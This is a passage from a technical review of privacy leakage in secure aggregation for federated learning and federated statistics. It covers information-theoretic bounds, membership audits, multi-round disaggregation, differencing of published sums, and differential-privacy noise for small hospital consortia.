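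The second term is the formula for a single number, multiplied by d*. It is about 0.35 d* nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for two users and 0.026 d* nats for twenty, or 0.5 and 0.037 bits per direction. With 10,000 directions and twenty users, this term alone allows a leak of 370 bits.

The first term allows for updates that do not exactly follow a bell curve. It shrinks with more users or larger batches, but Elkordy and colleagues give no value for C, so Ngo and colleagues object that nobody can compute the bound. The second term alone is not an upper limit, so it shows how the leak changes with the number of users but not how large it can be.

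Users who drop out or collude with the server do not count towards N. If four of ten hospitals collude with the server, the bound for N = 6 applies to the other six. If only one honest hospital remains, the bound becomes infinite.

The proof assumes that all users draw their data independently from the same distribution. It also assumes that the entries of an update become independent once a linear transformation has removed the correlations between them, which is true of updates that follow a bell curve. But Elkordy and colleagues acknowledge that the models of training behind the second assumption require smooth functions. Many deep neural networks don't meet that requirement, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

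### Five per cent of a batch

Elkordy and colleagues divided CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, among 50 simulated users and formed groups of 2 to 50. They estimated the leakage with a small neural network, which can miss information that a stronger one would detect. With batches of 32 photographs, the leakage per round fell below 5% of a batch's entropy at about 20 users. For handwritten digits, it fell below 2%.

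Five per cent of the information in a batch can be more than the information in a whole photograph. Elkordy and colleagues estimated the entropy of one photograph at 1,403 bits, so a batch of 32 has almost 45,000 bits, and 5% of that is about 2,245. A server could not necessarily recover a whole photograph from this, because the information may be spread thinly over all 32.

The percentages also depend on how much data they are measured against. With 20 users, increasing the batch from 16 to 256 photographs reduced the leakage from about 12% to under 1%. But the batch was 16 times as large, which alone would reduce 12% to 0.75%, so the number of bits leaked may hardly have changed. When users trained on all their data instead of one batch, the leakage fell below 0.1%, but this was measured against the entropy of 1,000 photographs. Elkordy and colleagues point out that the absolute amounts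 were comparable.

Larger models leaked more, but the leakage grew more slowly than the number of parameters. This fits the bound, in which d* replaces the full model size. Elkordy and colleagues also tried to reconstruct handwritten digits from the summed updates. As more users joined, image quality fell at almost the same rate as the estimated information. Their measure is therefore a reasonable guide to how hard it is to reconstruct data the server has never seen.

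### Telling two updates apart

Ngo and colleagues gave the server an easier task. The server receives two possible updates for one client and a sum that contains one of them, and must decide which one the client sent. They call this a membership inference attack, though the term usually refers to working out whether a particular record was in the training data.

The server in Ngo and colleagues' test follows the protocol and sees the sum from only the first round. It knows the starting model and can simulate the training, so it also knows how clients' updates typically vary. Of the 100 clients, 60, 70 or 90 took part. One model had 210 parameters and was trained on census records, and the other had 7,850 and was trained to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers drew several thousand updates for the smaller model and 1,000 for the larger, then chose the pair for each model that should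 be easiest to tell apart.

The server can mistake the first update for the second or vice versa. A server that guesses at random makes each mistake half the time. For the smaller model, both error rates could be as low as 0.005 at the same time, and for the larger model they were lower still. Raising the number of clients from 60 to 90 improved privacy only a little. Ngo and colleagues cite a benchmark by which a system with error rates of 0.07 already counts as not private.

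The two candidates are complete updates that can come from entirely different batches of data. Two updates that differ by a single record would usually be much closer together, so the test does not show that the server could detect whether a hospital had included one particular patient among thousands.

### Why large models are hard to hide

The other clients' updates act as noise that hides the one the server is looking for. Ngo and colleagues express the distance between two candidates in standard deviations of this noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and the server sets its two error rates equal, each is about 31% at a distance of 1, 7% at 3 and 0.6% at 5.

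They show that for the pair that is easiest to distinguish, this distance Δ satisfies

Δ ≥ 2√(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of other clients. To see why, suppose that the entries of an update have a typical size of at most r. The update, viewed as an arrow in d dimensions, then has a length of at most r√d, and two such arrows pointing in opposite directions end 2r√d apart. The n other updates together produce noise with a standard deviation of at most r√n in at least one direction. If the two candidates lie along that direction, dividing their distance by the noise gives 2√(d/n).

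Small differences in many parameters thus add up to a large distance. For Δ to be no greater than 1, the sum needs at least four other clients for every parameter:

| Numbers in the update | Smallest Δ with 9 others | Smallest Δ with 89 others | Others needed for Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 4 |
| 210 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 840 |
| 7,850 | 59 | 19 | 31,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 667 | 212 | 4,000,000 |

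Four other participants can hide a single number fairly well by this standard, but hiding a model with a million parameters would take four million other participants in the same sum. Even in the cross-device setting, a server typically selects no more than 5,000 phones per round.

The formula gives a minimum for the worst possible pair, and real updates may not be so close to opposite extremes. In the test with 210 parameters, however, the real pair was easier to distinguish than the minimum implies. With 60 to 90 clients, the formula corresponds to error rates of 3% to 6%, several times the 0.5% that Ngo and colleagues measured.

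Dividing the model into small pieces and summing each separately does not help, because the server can combine what it learns from all the pieces. Ngo and colleagues left out the rounding that real protocols apply to updates. Rounding can make the server's task slightly harder, but it would do so even without secure aggregation.

### Average and worst case

The server needs only one bit to choose between two equally likely candidates. For the model with 210 parameters and 60 clients, the logarithmic term in Elkordy and colleagues' bound allows 2.5 bits, if the updates vary in all 210 directions. For 7,850 parameters, it allows 95 bits. Leaking a tiny fraction of the data can therefore be enough to recognise an update, though reconstructing an unknown photograph takes far more information.

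The two studies also differ in which updates they consider. Mutual information is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For three participants with values from 0 to 99, the average leak is 0.316 bits, but if all three enter 0, the total reveals every value. This happens once in a million sums, so it barely affects the average. Ngo and colleagues instead looked for the updates that were easiest to distinguish, because an average is a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed participants.

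Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee. It requires that changing one participant's data, or one record, makes no set of results more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small additional probability δ. If δ is zero, error rates of 0.005 in the audit of the smaller model require an ε of at least 5.3, so some results would be about 200 times as likely with one candidate as with the other.

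In *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition*, Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr (2024) examined whether the other participants' updates can provide differential privacy by themselves. In a counterexample they take from Elkordy and colleagues' paper, three of four users have only zeros in the last quarter of their updates, while the fourth has nonzero values there. If changing one of the fourth user's records alters those values, the server can see the exact difference. No finite ε can bound this leak, even though it could be small on average if it rarely occurred.

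The same problem can occur without any zeros. Each record pushes the model in a certain direction, and the other records can hide it only if their directions can be combined to produce the same push. Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr prove that differential privacy at any useful δ requires such a combination to exist. Suppose 20 hospitals have 1,000 records each and train a model with a million parameters. Their records cover at most 20,000 of the million dimensions, so a new record's direction can easily fall outside them.

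Low variety among the updates therefore has opposite effects on the two measures. If the updates vary in only a few directions, d* is small, and so is the logarithmic term for the average leak. But there is no noise in the other directions, so an unusual update stands out completely there.

Elkordy and colleagues argue that such outliers are very unlikely when everyone's data come from the same distribution. Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr cite evidence that the updates of large networks settle into a small set of directions during training. If the updates also varied randomly in all of those directions, adding them together could protect each one. But checking this would require inspecting the individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that large models will hardly ever meet the conditions in practice and that participants still need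 to add noise.

### A few dissimilar institutions

Hospitals rarely resemble the identical users in Elkordy and colleagues' proof. They differ in size, for one thing. If the values are independent and follow bell curves, the formula for a single number becomes

I = ½ log₂(1 + σ² / σ²_others)

where σ² is the variance of one hospital's value and σ²_others is the combined variance of the rest. In a group of five equal hospitals, an outsider learns 0.16 bits about each. If one hospital's value varies ten times as widely as each of the others, the outsider learns 2.35 bits about the large hospital and only 0.007 about each small one. The large hospital hides the small ones, but they cannot hide it. Federated training often has the same imbalance, since the server gives more weight to participants with more records.

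Elkordy and colleagues also tested groups whose members held different kinds of data. In one test, they gave simulated users different mixtures of photograph categories, in groups of 2 to 20. In another, they used handwriting from 3,500 people, in groups of 2 to 50. Average leakage still fell in both tests as the group grew. In the handwriting test, however, they drew the target's companions at random from all 3,500 writers each round. A consortium of hospitals has the same members in every round, so an institution with unusual patients cannot rely on later rounds to group it with similar ones.

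When Ngo and colleagues gave their clients different mixtures of digits, the server made even fewer mistakes than before. The estimated ε reached the highest value that the number of trials could establish, so the true value may be higher. The dissimilar data had increased the difference between the most different updates. The average leak can therefore fall with every new participant while the most unusual participant remains easy to recognise.

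Both studies also assume that participants' data are independent of one another. But case numbers at hospitals in the same region may rise and fall together, for example during an epidemic. In the extreme case where three hospitals always have equal numbers, a total of 24 reveals that each has 8. Ngo and colleagues therefore describe independence as the best case for privacy.

Dependence between participants' values can hide those values as well as expose them. If patients only move between hospitals within a group, the changes in patient numbers always add up to 0, and the total reveals nothing about how many moved. When participants' values rise and fall together, the figures for independent participants understate what the sum reveals. In later training rounds, participants also start from a model they have all shaped, and the leakage accumulates.

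### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Few recent measurements cover groups as small as a typical hospital consortium. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested reconstructing images from the summed updates of four clients adapting an image-recognition model. Each client used a batch of one or four images from CIFAR10, so a sum covered at most 16 images. The attack still recovered meaningful information, with the help of a generative model that had learned what plausible images look like. Reconstruction became harder as the sum included more updates. Hospitals would normally use larger batches, which should make it even harder.

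*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports mostly failed attempts to reconstruct images from model updates. The researchers repeated each attack from different starting points and searched for the settings that gave the best images, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the failures. Reconstruction evidently depends heavily on the circumstances. These results do not contradict the audit by Ngo and colleagues, because the server in that audit did not have to produce an image.

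*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* tested donor recognition on data from 261 people with and without lupus. The score is how often the attack ranked a donor whose data went into the result above one whose data did not, so random guessing scores 0.5. The attack scored 0.906 when the coordinator could see each institution's separate pattern, and 0.609 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.68) when it could see only the merged pattern.

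The improvement came from having more people behind each pattern. A separate pattern based on 20 donors gave a score of 0.98, while one based on 130 donors gave 0.61, about the same as the merged pattern's score. Secure aggregation therefore helps most when many small institutions take part, because it hides the patterns based on only a few people. An institution that already has enough donors gains much less by this measure.

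The study simulated the effect of secure aggregation without running a cryptographic protocol, and it tried only one kind of membership attack, so a better attack might score higher. It also tested how well the merged pattern could predict donors' characteristics, and the predictions scored 0.81 for ancestry and 0.65 for sex on the same scale. Secure aggregation cannot prevent this, because the published pattern is related to ancestry in these donors.

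## Many sums about the same participants

Suppose twenty hospitals securely add up their cases of a disease and publish the total, 140. A few weeks later they repeat the count without hospital C and get 135. If no hospital's number has changed, C has 5 cases. Each total on its own hides C's number well, but subtracting one from the other reveals it. A larger group would not help, since the same subtraction works with a thousand hospitals.

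The result can be inaccurate only if the other hospitals' numbers change. If those hospitals had three new cases between them, the second total would be 138, and the subtraction would give 2 instead of 5.

Totals can reveal each participant's number even when no two of them differ by a single participant. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 12, 7 and 5 cases and publish a total for each pair: 19 for A and B, 12 for B and C, and 17 for A and C. Only one set of three numbers fits all three totals. Each total is an equation with the hospitals' numbers as unknowns, and enough different equations have only one solution.

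Security proofs do not rule this out. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) proves that its servers learn only each round's sum, over any number of rounds, because every round uses fresh random numbers. Both examples remain possible under this proof because they use only the published sums. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review of privacy methods for devices that record brain activity, warns that others may exploit summed results unless there is protection across rounds and a limit on unusual queries.

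### A series of ordinary statistics

Even a simple analysis releases several sums about the same people. Malpetti and colleagues describe a typical sequence: the sample size, the mean of each variable, the variances, the correlations, and finally the matrix XᵀX, which contains a sum of products for every pair of variables. For ten variables, the sample size, means, variances and correlations alone make 66 figures. Malpetti and colleagues caution that the server may learn more as the operations become more complex.

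In a very small study, such a series can reveal everything. Suppose several hospitals have only two patients with a disease between them and analyse their ages and radiation doses:

| Statistic | Value | What follows from it and the earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 2 | There are two patients |
| Mean age | 65 | Their ages add up to 130 |
| Variance of age | 50 | They are 60 and 70 years old |
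| Mean dose | 40 | Their doses add up to 80 |
| Variance of dose | 200 | They received 30 and 50 |
| Correlation | 1 | The older patient received the higher dose |

Together, the six figures give both patients' records in full, although no single figure reveals either record. With a thousand patients and ten variables, there would be 66 figures, too few to determine the 10,000 values. The danger then comes mainly from small subgroups and from repeating the analysis after a small change. If one patient joins a study of 48, anyone who has the exact sums from before and after can work out that patient's age, dose and every other variable.

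Rounding published figures helps protect against outsiders. If the published mean age rises from 66.0 to 66.1, the new patient could be from 67 to 75 years old. But the coordinator of a secure sum usually receives exact figures.

Withholding a figure doesn't protect it if the server can calculate it from the others. Malpetti and colleagues give an example from genetics, where researchers count how often each of the four DNA letters occurs at a given position. The server needs only three of these counts, because it can work out the fourth from those three and the sample size.

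### Users who come and go

Training a model produces a much longer series of sums, often with different participants in each round. In *Securing Secure Aggregation*, Güler and colleagues (2021) examined a server that follows the protocol, selects users at random and knows who took part in each round. They assumed the worst case, in which each user's local model stays the same from round to round. This is nearly true late in training, when the shared model hardly changes. It also happens if the server keeps sending out the same model.

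They prove that in this case the server can almost certainly work out every user's model after about as many rounds as there are users, provided that it selects a fixed share of the users each time. They also tested this on a model that was still changing slightly. With 40 users, of whom 8 took part in each round, the server estimated the individual models from 40 late rounds with an average squared error of 0.17%. By then all the local models resembled the shared one, so the low error does not show how well the server could tell one user's model from another's.

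A service with ten million phones would need about ten million rounds, and each phone will probably take part only once. The result therefore matters most for groups of dozens or hundreds of users who return often.

In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) examined a server that has no list of who took part in each round, only the records that operators keep to monitor devices, such as how often each phone trained in the last ten rounds. In a simulation with 1,024 users, a tenth of whom took part in each round, these records and the sums from 2,048 rounds were enough to reconstruct the complete list, which let the server separate the users' updates. The server generally needed more rounds if the records were less detailed or more users took part in each round.

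The server succeeded much more reliably if it kept the model fixed. It reconstructed the attendance list in nearly all the settings Lam and colleagues tried with the model fixed, 100 users and 200 rounds. When the model kept changing, the attack worked only if users trained lightly between rounds, and it typically failed with a learning rate ten times as high. Sami and Güler's experiment, in which the server reconstructed images after 500 rounds, also kept the model fixed. A server that does this is not strictly semi-honest, because it is supposed to update the model. Participants could notice receiving the same model twice and refuse to train on it again.

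Once the server has separated the updates, a large group no longer offers much protection. Lam and colleagues reconstructed images from one user's separated update in a group of 100. The best image scored 18.6 on a standard scale of image quality, compared with 13.3 for an image from the sum of ten users' updates. It also scored higher than an image from a single update seen directly (16.0), probably because the separated update was an average over many rounds.

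Lam and colleagues suggest adding noise to the updates or the device records, or collecting fewer records. They acknowledge that this could make the system harder to manage, because operators use the records to find faults and avoid draining batteries.

### Ranking participants by the quality of their data

A server can learn something about each participant without recovering anyone's update. In *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020) asked whether a server could tell which participants had good or poor data. Their server follows the protocol, knows who took part in each round and has a small set of test images. It relates the model's progress in each round to who took part. This also works during normal training because the updates don't have to stay constant.

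The researchers gave participants images whose labels ranged from all correct for the best participant to all random for the worst. They tested groups of 5, 25 and 100 participants, from which the server selected 2, 5 and 10 respectively in each round. After 100 rounds, the server's ranking was better than chance for every combination of group size, dataset and model, though it was less accurate in larger groups. Real hospitals probably differ much less in data quality than these participants, which should make them harder to rank.

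A reputation for poor records could embarrass a hospital or cost it money. But the same information can help a consortium find faulty data that secure aggregation would otherwise hide. When one of five participants sent deliberately reversed updates, its score fell 23 to 27 points below the others' average. With 100 participants, the gap was only 1.4 to 5 points.

Pejó and colleagues say that the simplest remedy is for everyone to take part in every round, although this requires more communication. The system could also hide who took part, or send the new model only to those selected for the next round.

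### Groups that always join together

So and colleagues' remedy is to divide users into fixed batches whose members always take part together. With eight users in four pairs, for example, the server selects two pairs in each round. It cannot separate the contributions of the two members of a pair, however it combines the sums. So and colleagues prove that any selection rule with this guarantee must use such batches.

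The drawback is that one missing user keeps the whole batch out. So and colleagues tested this with 120 users, and the server selected 12 of them per round to train an image classifier. The second column of the table applies their formula to users who are each unavailable 30% of the time. In the accuracy tests, users were unavailable 10% to 50% of the time.

| Users per batch | Rounds that can go ahead | Accuracy with similar data | Accuracy with dissimilar data |
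|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | Almost all | 64.6% | 45.2% |
| 3 | Almost all | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 99% | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| 6 | 70% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| 12 (fixed full groups) | 13% | 55.7% | 37.7% |

Small batches hardly reduced accuracy. With dissimilar data, accuracy was even higher than with random selection, probably because the server also favored users who had taken part less often. Without batches, this preference gave an accuracy of 47.9%. With similar data, fixed groups of twelve lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points because so many rounds could not take place.

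A batch of three protects its members only as well as a sum of three does, and all three must stay until the end of the round. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues can deliver a sum even if some users drop out midway. If a dropout split a batch, the server would have to discard the round before obtaining the sum.

Another approach is to limit each user's total exposure. If participants add noise for differential privacy, their privacy losses can add up over the rounds. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) gives the simplest bound, a total loss of at most Tε over T rounds with a loss of ε each. *PAUSE* (2025) describes a way to select users so that each one's total loss stays below a fixed budget.

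### A few institutions in every round

A consortium of hospitals usually follows the remedy of Pejó and colleagues already, because all its members must join every update, which in effect makes them a single batch. If the membership never changes, every sum covers the same hospitals, so the coordinator cannot isolate one by comparing rounds.

A fixed group can also simplify the cryptography. *Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation via Code-Based Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) describes a protocol in which participants can reuse their keys for many rounds, but only if the group stays the same.

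Participants can still subtract their own values from the sum in every round. Pejó, Biczók and Ács use this to let each participant estimate how much it has contributed, by comparing the joint model with a version that leaves out its own update.

Occasionally, a hospital may join late, leave the study or lose its connection. With additive secret sharing among all the hospitals, the protocol produces no result if one is missing, so nobody can compare totals with and without it. But if the others start again without the missing hospital, they create this pair of totals. A protocol that tolerates dropouts produces both totals automatically. A consortium therefore has to decide whether getting an exact total on time is worth revealing the absent hospital's number.

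Newcomers pose the same problem. Suppose five hospitals publish a total, then a sixth joins and the total rises by 9. If the other counts are unchanged, the sixth hospital has 9 cases. The consortium could apply the logic of So and colleagues' batches and admit several newcomers at once, preferably at least three, since with only two, each could subtract its own count from the increase to find the other's.

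Alternatively, the hospitals could publish a separate total for the patients enrolled in each period instead of a running total. The new total would not include the old patients, so the subtraction would no longer isolate the newcomer's number. This helps less if a hospital has about the same number of new patients every year.

### Questions about subgroups

Researchers can create overlapping sums even when the participants stay the same. Suppose a study has 24 patients, of whom 23 are under 80. If a researcher requests the mean dose for all patients and for those under 80, they can calculate the remaining patient's dose from the two means and the group sizes.

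DataSHIELD, a widely used program for federated analysis, has controls against this. Researchers send commands to a server at each institution and receive summary statistics. Cadman, Slofstra and colleagues (2025), in *‘dstidyverse’*, describe an extension that blocks any subset that has too few rows or is too close in size to the original dataset. They acknowledge that filtering could still be misused, so institutions can choose a stricter mode that blocks filtering altogether.

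*DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the program's other controls. By default, a subset must have at least three rows, and the program withholds a table if any cell represents fewer than three observations. Institutions should also provide a snapshot of their data instead of a live dataset. A researcher who asks the same question on Monday and Friday then gets the same answer, even if a hospital has admitted a patient in between.

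These controls reduce the risk without removing it. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* acknowledges that an authorised researcher with bad intentions may be able to recreate some individual data through a series of unusual calculations. It reports no known case of this. The servers log every analysis, so an institution could identify the person responsible and withdraw their access, but only after the data had leaked.

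Checking the whole series in advance would be safer. With the fixed program that Ballhausen and colleagues suggest for routine use after the Munich–Rome study, the hospitals could look for overlapping subgroups before the first result appeared. But researchers would lose some freedom to follow up unexpected findings. An institution that allows open-ended questions has to compare each new request with everything it has already released, including results from other projects that used the same patients.

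### When someone withdraws their data

European law gives people a right to have their data erased, and removing someone's records from a model creates another before-and-after comparison. *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning* (2025) examines a server that has the model as it was before and after a removal. The difference between the two versions can reveal the labels of the removed data, which could be diagnoses in a medical model.

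Participants can exploit removals too. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) examines a system in which the server stores sums much like XᵀX and sends everyone an updated model after each change. A malicious participant cannot see these sums, but it can submit its own changes and observe how the model changes in response. In simulations with 50 participants, it recovered the deleted record's label in every test, as long as the server sent models with high numerical precision.

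The attack requires unusual conditions. With 512 features and ten categories, the participant needs at least 104 responses to its own changes to identify the sums before and after a deletion. Nobody else must change anything while it collects each set of responses, and only one deletion can happen between the two sets. If several records are deleted at once, the participant learns only their combined contribution. The server in the simulations also did not check whether participants owned the records they added or deleted.

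Quan and Montana suggest sending out models less often, grouping changes or adding noise. Lower numerical precision also made it much harder to recover individual records. Checking ownership would stop fabricated changes, but a participant could still learn from valid additions of its own data. For a hospital consortium, the simplest of these measures is to process withdrawals in groups, although patients would wait longer for their data to be removed from the model.

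### A server that breaks the rules

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) shows that a malicious server can defeat secure aggregation by sending participants different models. The paper argues that systems must prevent such inconsistencies at their source, because a defence against one attack would still allow others. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists the threat and recommends checking that all participants have received the same model.

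*Flamingo* (2023) builds this check into pairwise masking. Participants derive their masks partly from a hash of the model they received. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the model does. The masks cancel only if everyone has the same model; otherwise, the server gets a meaningless result. According to the paper, this adds no overhead. A few hospitals that can contact one another directly could also compare hashes before each round.

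Neither check would detect a server that sends everyone the same model round after round, which is when Lam and colleagues' attack worked best. Each hospital would have to compare the new model with earlier ones to notice this.

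## Adding noise when there are few participants

Minimum counts and fixed batches block particular subtractions, but somebody may find another one. Differential privacy is a more general protection in which someone adds random noise to the total before anyone else sees it, so every calculation based on the total is uncertain. If hospitals A and B receive 22 instead of their true total of 19, A subtracts its own 12 cases and gets 10 for B, which really has 7. A knows that 10 may be wrong, but not by how much.

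### What differential privacy promises

A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set of possible results S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record or, if the aim is to hide a hospital, in everything that hospital contributes. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is zero in the strictest form.

*Adherence to non-pharmaceutical interventions following COVID-19 vaccination* (Rader, Sehgal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates an ε of ln 3, about 1.1, with a coin toss. A person asked a yes-or-no question tosses a coin, tells the truth on heads and picks an answer at random on tails. People whose true answer is yes say yes 75% of the time, and those whose true answer is no say yes 25% of the time. Either answer is therefore at most three times as likely from one group as from the other. Someone who thought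 a true yes and a true no equally likely before hearing the response can be at most 75% sure afterwards.

An exact sum fails this test for every ε. The procedure returns 19 with probability 1 when there are 19 cases and with probability 0 when there are 18, so no finite multiple of the second probability can reach the first. Secure aggregation also fails the test because it still outputs the exact sum.

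The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows. *Distributed HDMM* (Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues, 2025) explains that no later calculation on the noisy result can undo the protection. But the values of ε can add up over several results from the same data, just as they do over rounds of training.

### Hiding a patient or hiding a hospital

A common way to protect a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The noise needs

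standard deviation = √2 × Δ / ε

The sensitivity, Δ, is the most that one patient or one hospital can change the count. Over a distance of Δ, the height of the curve changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the limit set by the definition.

The Munich–Rome study had 48 patients, 19 of them women. Suppose the hospitals had added noise to the number of women, with ε = 1, before publishing it. One patient can change this number by at most 1, so the noise needs a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published number would be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time.

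Hiding a whole hospital requires much more noise. Each hospital had 24 patients, so its number of women could be anything from 0 to 24. The sensitivity is therefore 24, and the noise's standard deviation is about 34. In 38% of cases, the published number of women would be impossible, either below 0 or above 48.

The smaller noise does not protect the hospitals from each other. If Munich subtracted its own 8 women from the noisy total, it would get Rome's 11, usually to within one or two. A guarantee of ε = 1 for one patient weakens to ε = 24 for 24 patients, which allows some results to be 26 billion times as likely with one set of patients as with another.

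Noise becomes less of a problem as more hospitals join, because its size stays the same while the total grows. The table assumes that each hospital has up to 24 cases, and 12 on average:

| Hospitals | Total cases | Noise that hides one patient | Noise that hides one hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 6% of the total | 141% of the total |
| 20 | 240 | 0.6% | 14% |
| 200 | 2,400 | 0.06% | 1.4% |

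Having more patients at each hospital makes it easier to hide one patient's contribution, but not a whole hospital's. Tertulino (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, treated five care units as separate participants. Together they had 466,351 admissions and a death rate of 1.98%, or about 9,200 deaths. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to hide one patient would hardly affect that total. But the unit with the most deaths must have at least a fifth of them, about 1,850, so hiding any unit's contribution would take a standard deviation of at least 2,600, or 28% of the total.

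These calculations are for a single published figure. If the hospitals spread a total ε of 1 evenly over ten counts about the same patients, each count needs ten times as much noise. Even hiding one patient then requires noise with a standard deviation of 14 in each count.

### Who adds the noise

In the central model, a trusted server computes the exact total and adds noise once, which gives the most accurate result. With secure aggregation, the server sees the exact total but no individual values. It must keep both the exact total and the noise secret, because a participant who learns the noise can subtract it from the noisy total to recover the exact one.

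In the local model, every participant adds the full amount of noise before sending its value, so nobody has to trust a server. *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (2020) explains that this is less accurate because each person has to distort their own data as much as a trusted server would distort everyone's sum. With N participants, the total noise has N times the variance it would have with a trusted server, and √N times the standard deviation. For twenty hospitals, the standard deviation of the total noise is 6.3 instead of 1.4 when hiding one patient, and 152 instead of 34 when hiding one hospital.

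NIST, the US standards institute, describes a compromise in which participants add a little noise and intermediaries called shufflers add more to each batch. This takes less noise than the local model but more than the central one.

Secure aggregation makes possible a distributed model, in which each participant adds only a share of the noise and the shares add up to the required amount. With twenty participants and noise drawn from a bell curve, each could add a twentieth of the required variance. A single noisy value would have too little protection on its own, but the cryptography ensures that nobody else sees it.

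Sedimo and colleagues use this approach to answer many counting questions at once. Their server first works out which combinations of counts will give the most accurate answers, and the participants compute those combinations and add their shares of noise. In simulations with thousands of participants, the protocol took less than a minute. It was about as accurate as a trusted server and much more accurate than the local and shuffled models. The privacy proof assumes that most participants are honest.

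### Subtracting one's own noise

Participants know how much noise they added, so they can subtract it from the total along with their own value. Only the others' noise then protects the others' data from them. *SPEED* (2020) accounts for this by counting only (n − 1)/n of the noise when one of n honest participants sees the result. If participants collude by sharing their noise with each other, they can subtract all of it, so none of it protects the others' data from them.

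Losing one hospital's share of the noise hardly matters when there are twenty hospitals, but when there are two, it removes half the variance. For Gaussian noise, ε is inversely proportional to the standard deviation in the standard formula, so a planned ε of 0.5 becomes 0.71. If two of three hospitals collude, only a third of the variance protects the other hospital, and ε rises to 0.87.

The participants can restore the intended guarantee by adding larger shares. Heikkilä, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2017), in *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data*, prove that the following amount is enough:

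σ²_share ≥ σ²_central / (N − T − 1)

Here σ²_central is the variance a trusted server would add, N is the number of participants, and T is the number who may drop out or reveal their noise to others. The extra 1 accounts for the participant who sees the result and knows its own share of the noise.

| Participants (N) | Drop out or reveal their noise (T) | Variance each must add, compared with a trusted server | Standard deviation of the total noise, compared with a trusted server |
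|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | All of it | 1.41 times |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1.22 times |
| 3 | 1 | All of it | 1.73 times |
| 5 | 0 | 1/4 | 1.12 times |
| 5 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.58 times |
| 20 | 0 | 1/19 | 1.03 times |
| 20 | 5 | 1/14 | 1.20 times |

With two participants, each has to add the full amount of noise, as in the local model, so secure aggregation doesn't make the result more accurate. The hospitals could e-mail each other their noisy numbers and keep the same privacy guarantee. The same is true of three hospitals if one might reveal its noise to another. If Munich and Rome each added enough Laplace noise to hide a whole hospital at ε = 1, the total noise would have a standard deviation of 48, equal to the number of patients in the study.

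*Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (2022) proposes a protocol in which participants do not know the exact noise they contribute, so even if all but one collude, they cannot remove it exactly. The paper acknowledges that they could still reduce it, for example by subtracting its average.

### The Google Health Studies cohort

Rader and colleagues combined secure aggregation with noise in a study of how Americans behaved before and after COVID-19 vaccination. Participants answered weekly surveys in the Google Health Studies app between November 2020 and August 2021, and their Android phones recorded how much time they spent at home and at work. Of the 9,318 people who consented, 5,952 contributed to the first queries and 3,808 to the last. Each phone held one person's data, so hiding a phone's contribution hid everything that person contributed.

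The phones added up their answers under secure aggregation, which protected individual answers even if the server colluded with up to 20% of the devices. The server then added Laplace noise to the totals before researchers could see them. Because the server added the noise, as in the central model, participants had to trust it with the exact totals.

Each comparison of two variables, such as vaccination and mask-wearing, had an ε of ln 3. For a count that one person can change by 1, this requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is small in a study of thousands. The main differences remained clear. For example, the odds of always wearing a mask in public were 1.69 times as high among partially vaccinated participants as among the fully vaccinated (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 1.89).

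The noise restricted the analysis because each subdivision leaves fewer people in each cell, while the noise per cell stays the same. Rader and colleagues therefore kept to comparisons of two variables, adjusted only for the time period, and could not control for several other differences between the groups at once.

One person could contribute to several related comparisons. If someone contributed to five, simply adding the privacy losses would allow a factor of 3⁵, or 243, instead of 3. The noisy totals are not public because neither the privacy analysis nor the participants' consent covered their release.

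### Partea's survival curves

In *Privacy-aware multi-institutional time-to-event studies*, Späth, Matschinske and colleagues (2022) developed Partea, a web-based tool for survival studies involving at least three institutions. The institutions use additive secret sharing to add up their monthly or daily tables. They can also add Laplace noise to the numbers of patients who die, remain at risk or leave the study at each time point.

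The tool is meant for institutions, but its noise protects individual patients because it assumes a sensitivity of 1, the most that one patient can change the result. For an institution with 24 patients, even the strongest setting, an ε of 0.75 per patient, gives the institution as a whole an ε of 18, which is weak protection.

Späth and colleagues tested the noise separately from the secret sharing, on four datasets of between 137 and 888 people. For each dataset and each ε, they generated 1,000 noisy survival curves and compared each with the exact curve using a log-rank test, a standard test for differences between survival curves. No curve differed significantly when ε was 3 or 2. The worst result was for the smallest dataset with an ε of 0.75, where 2.4% of the curves differed significantly.

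This test is easy to pass in small studies. With 137 patients, two curves must be quite far apart for a log-rank test to show a significant difference, so a curve can pass and still give a misleading median survival time.

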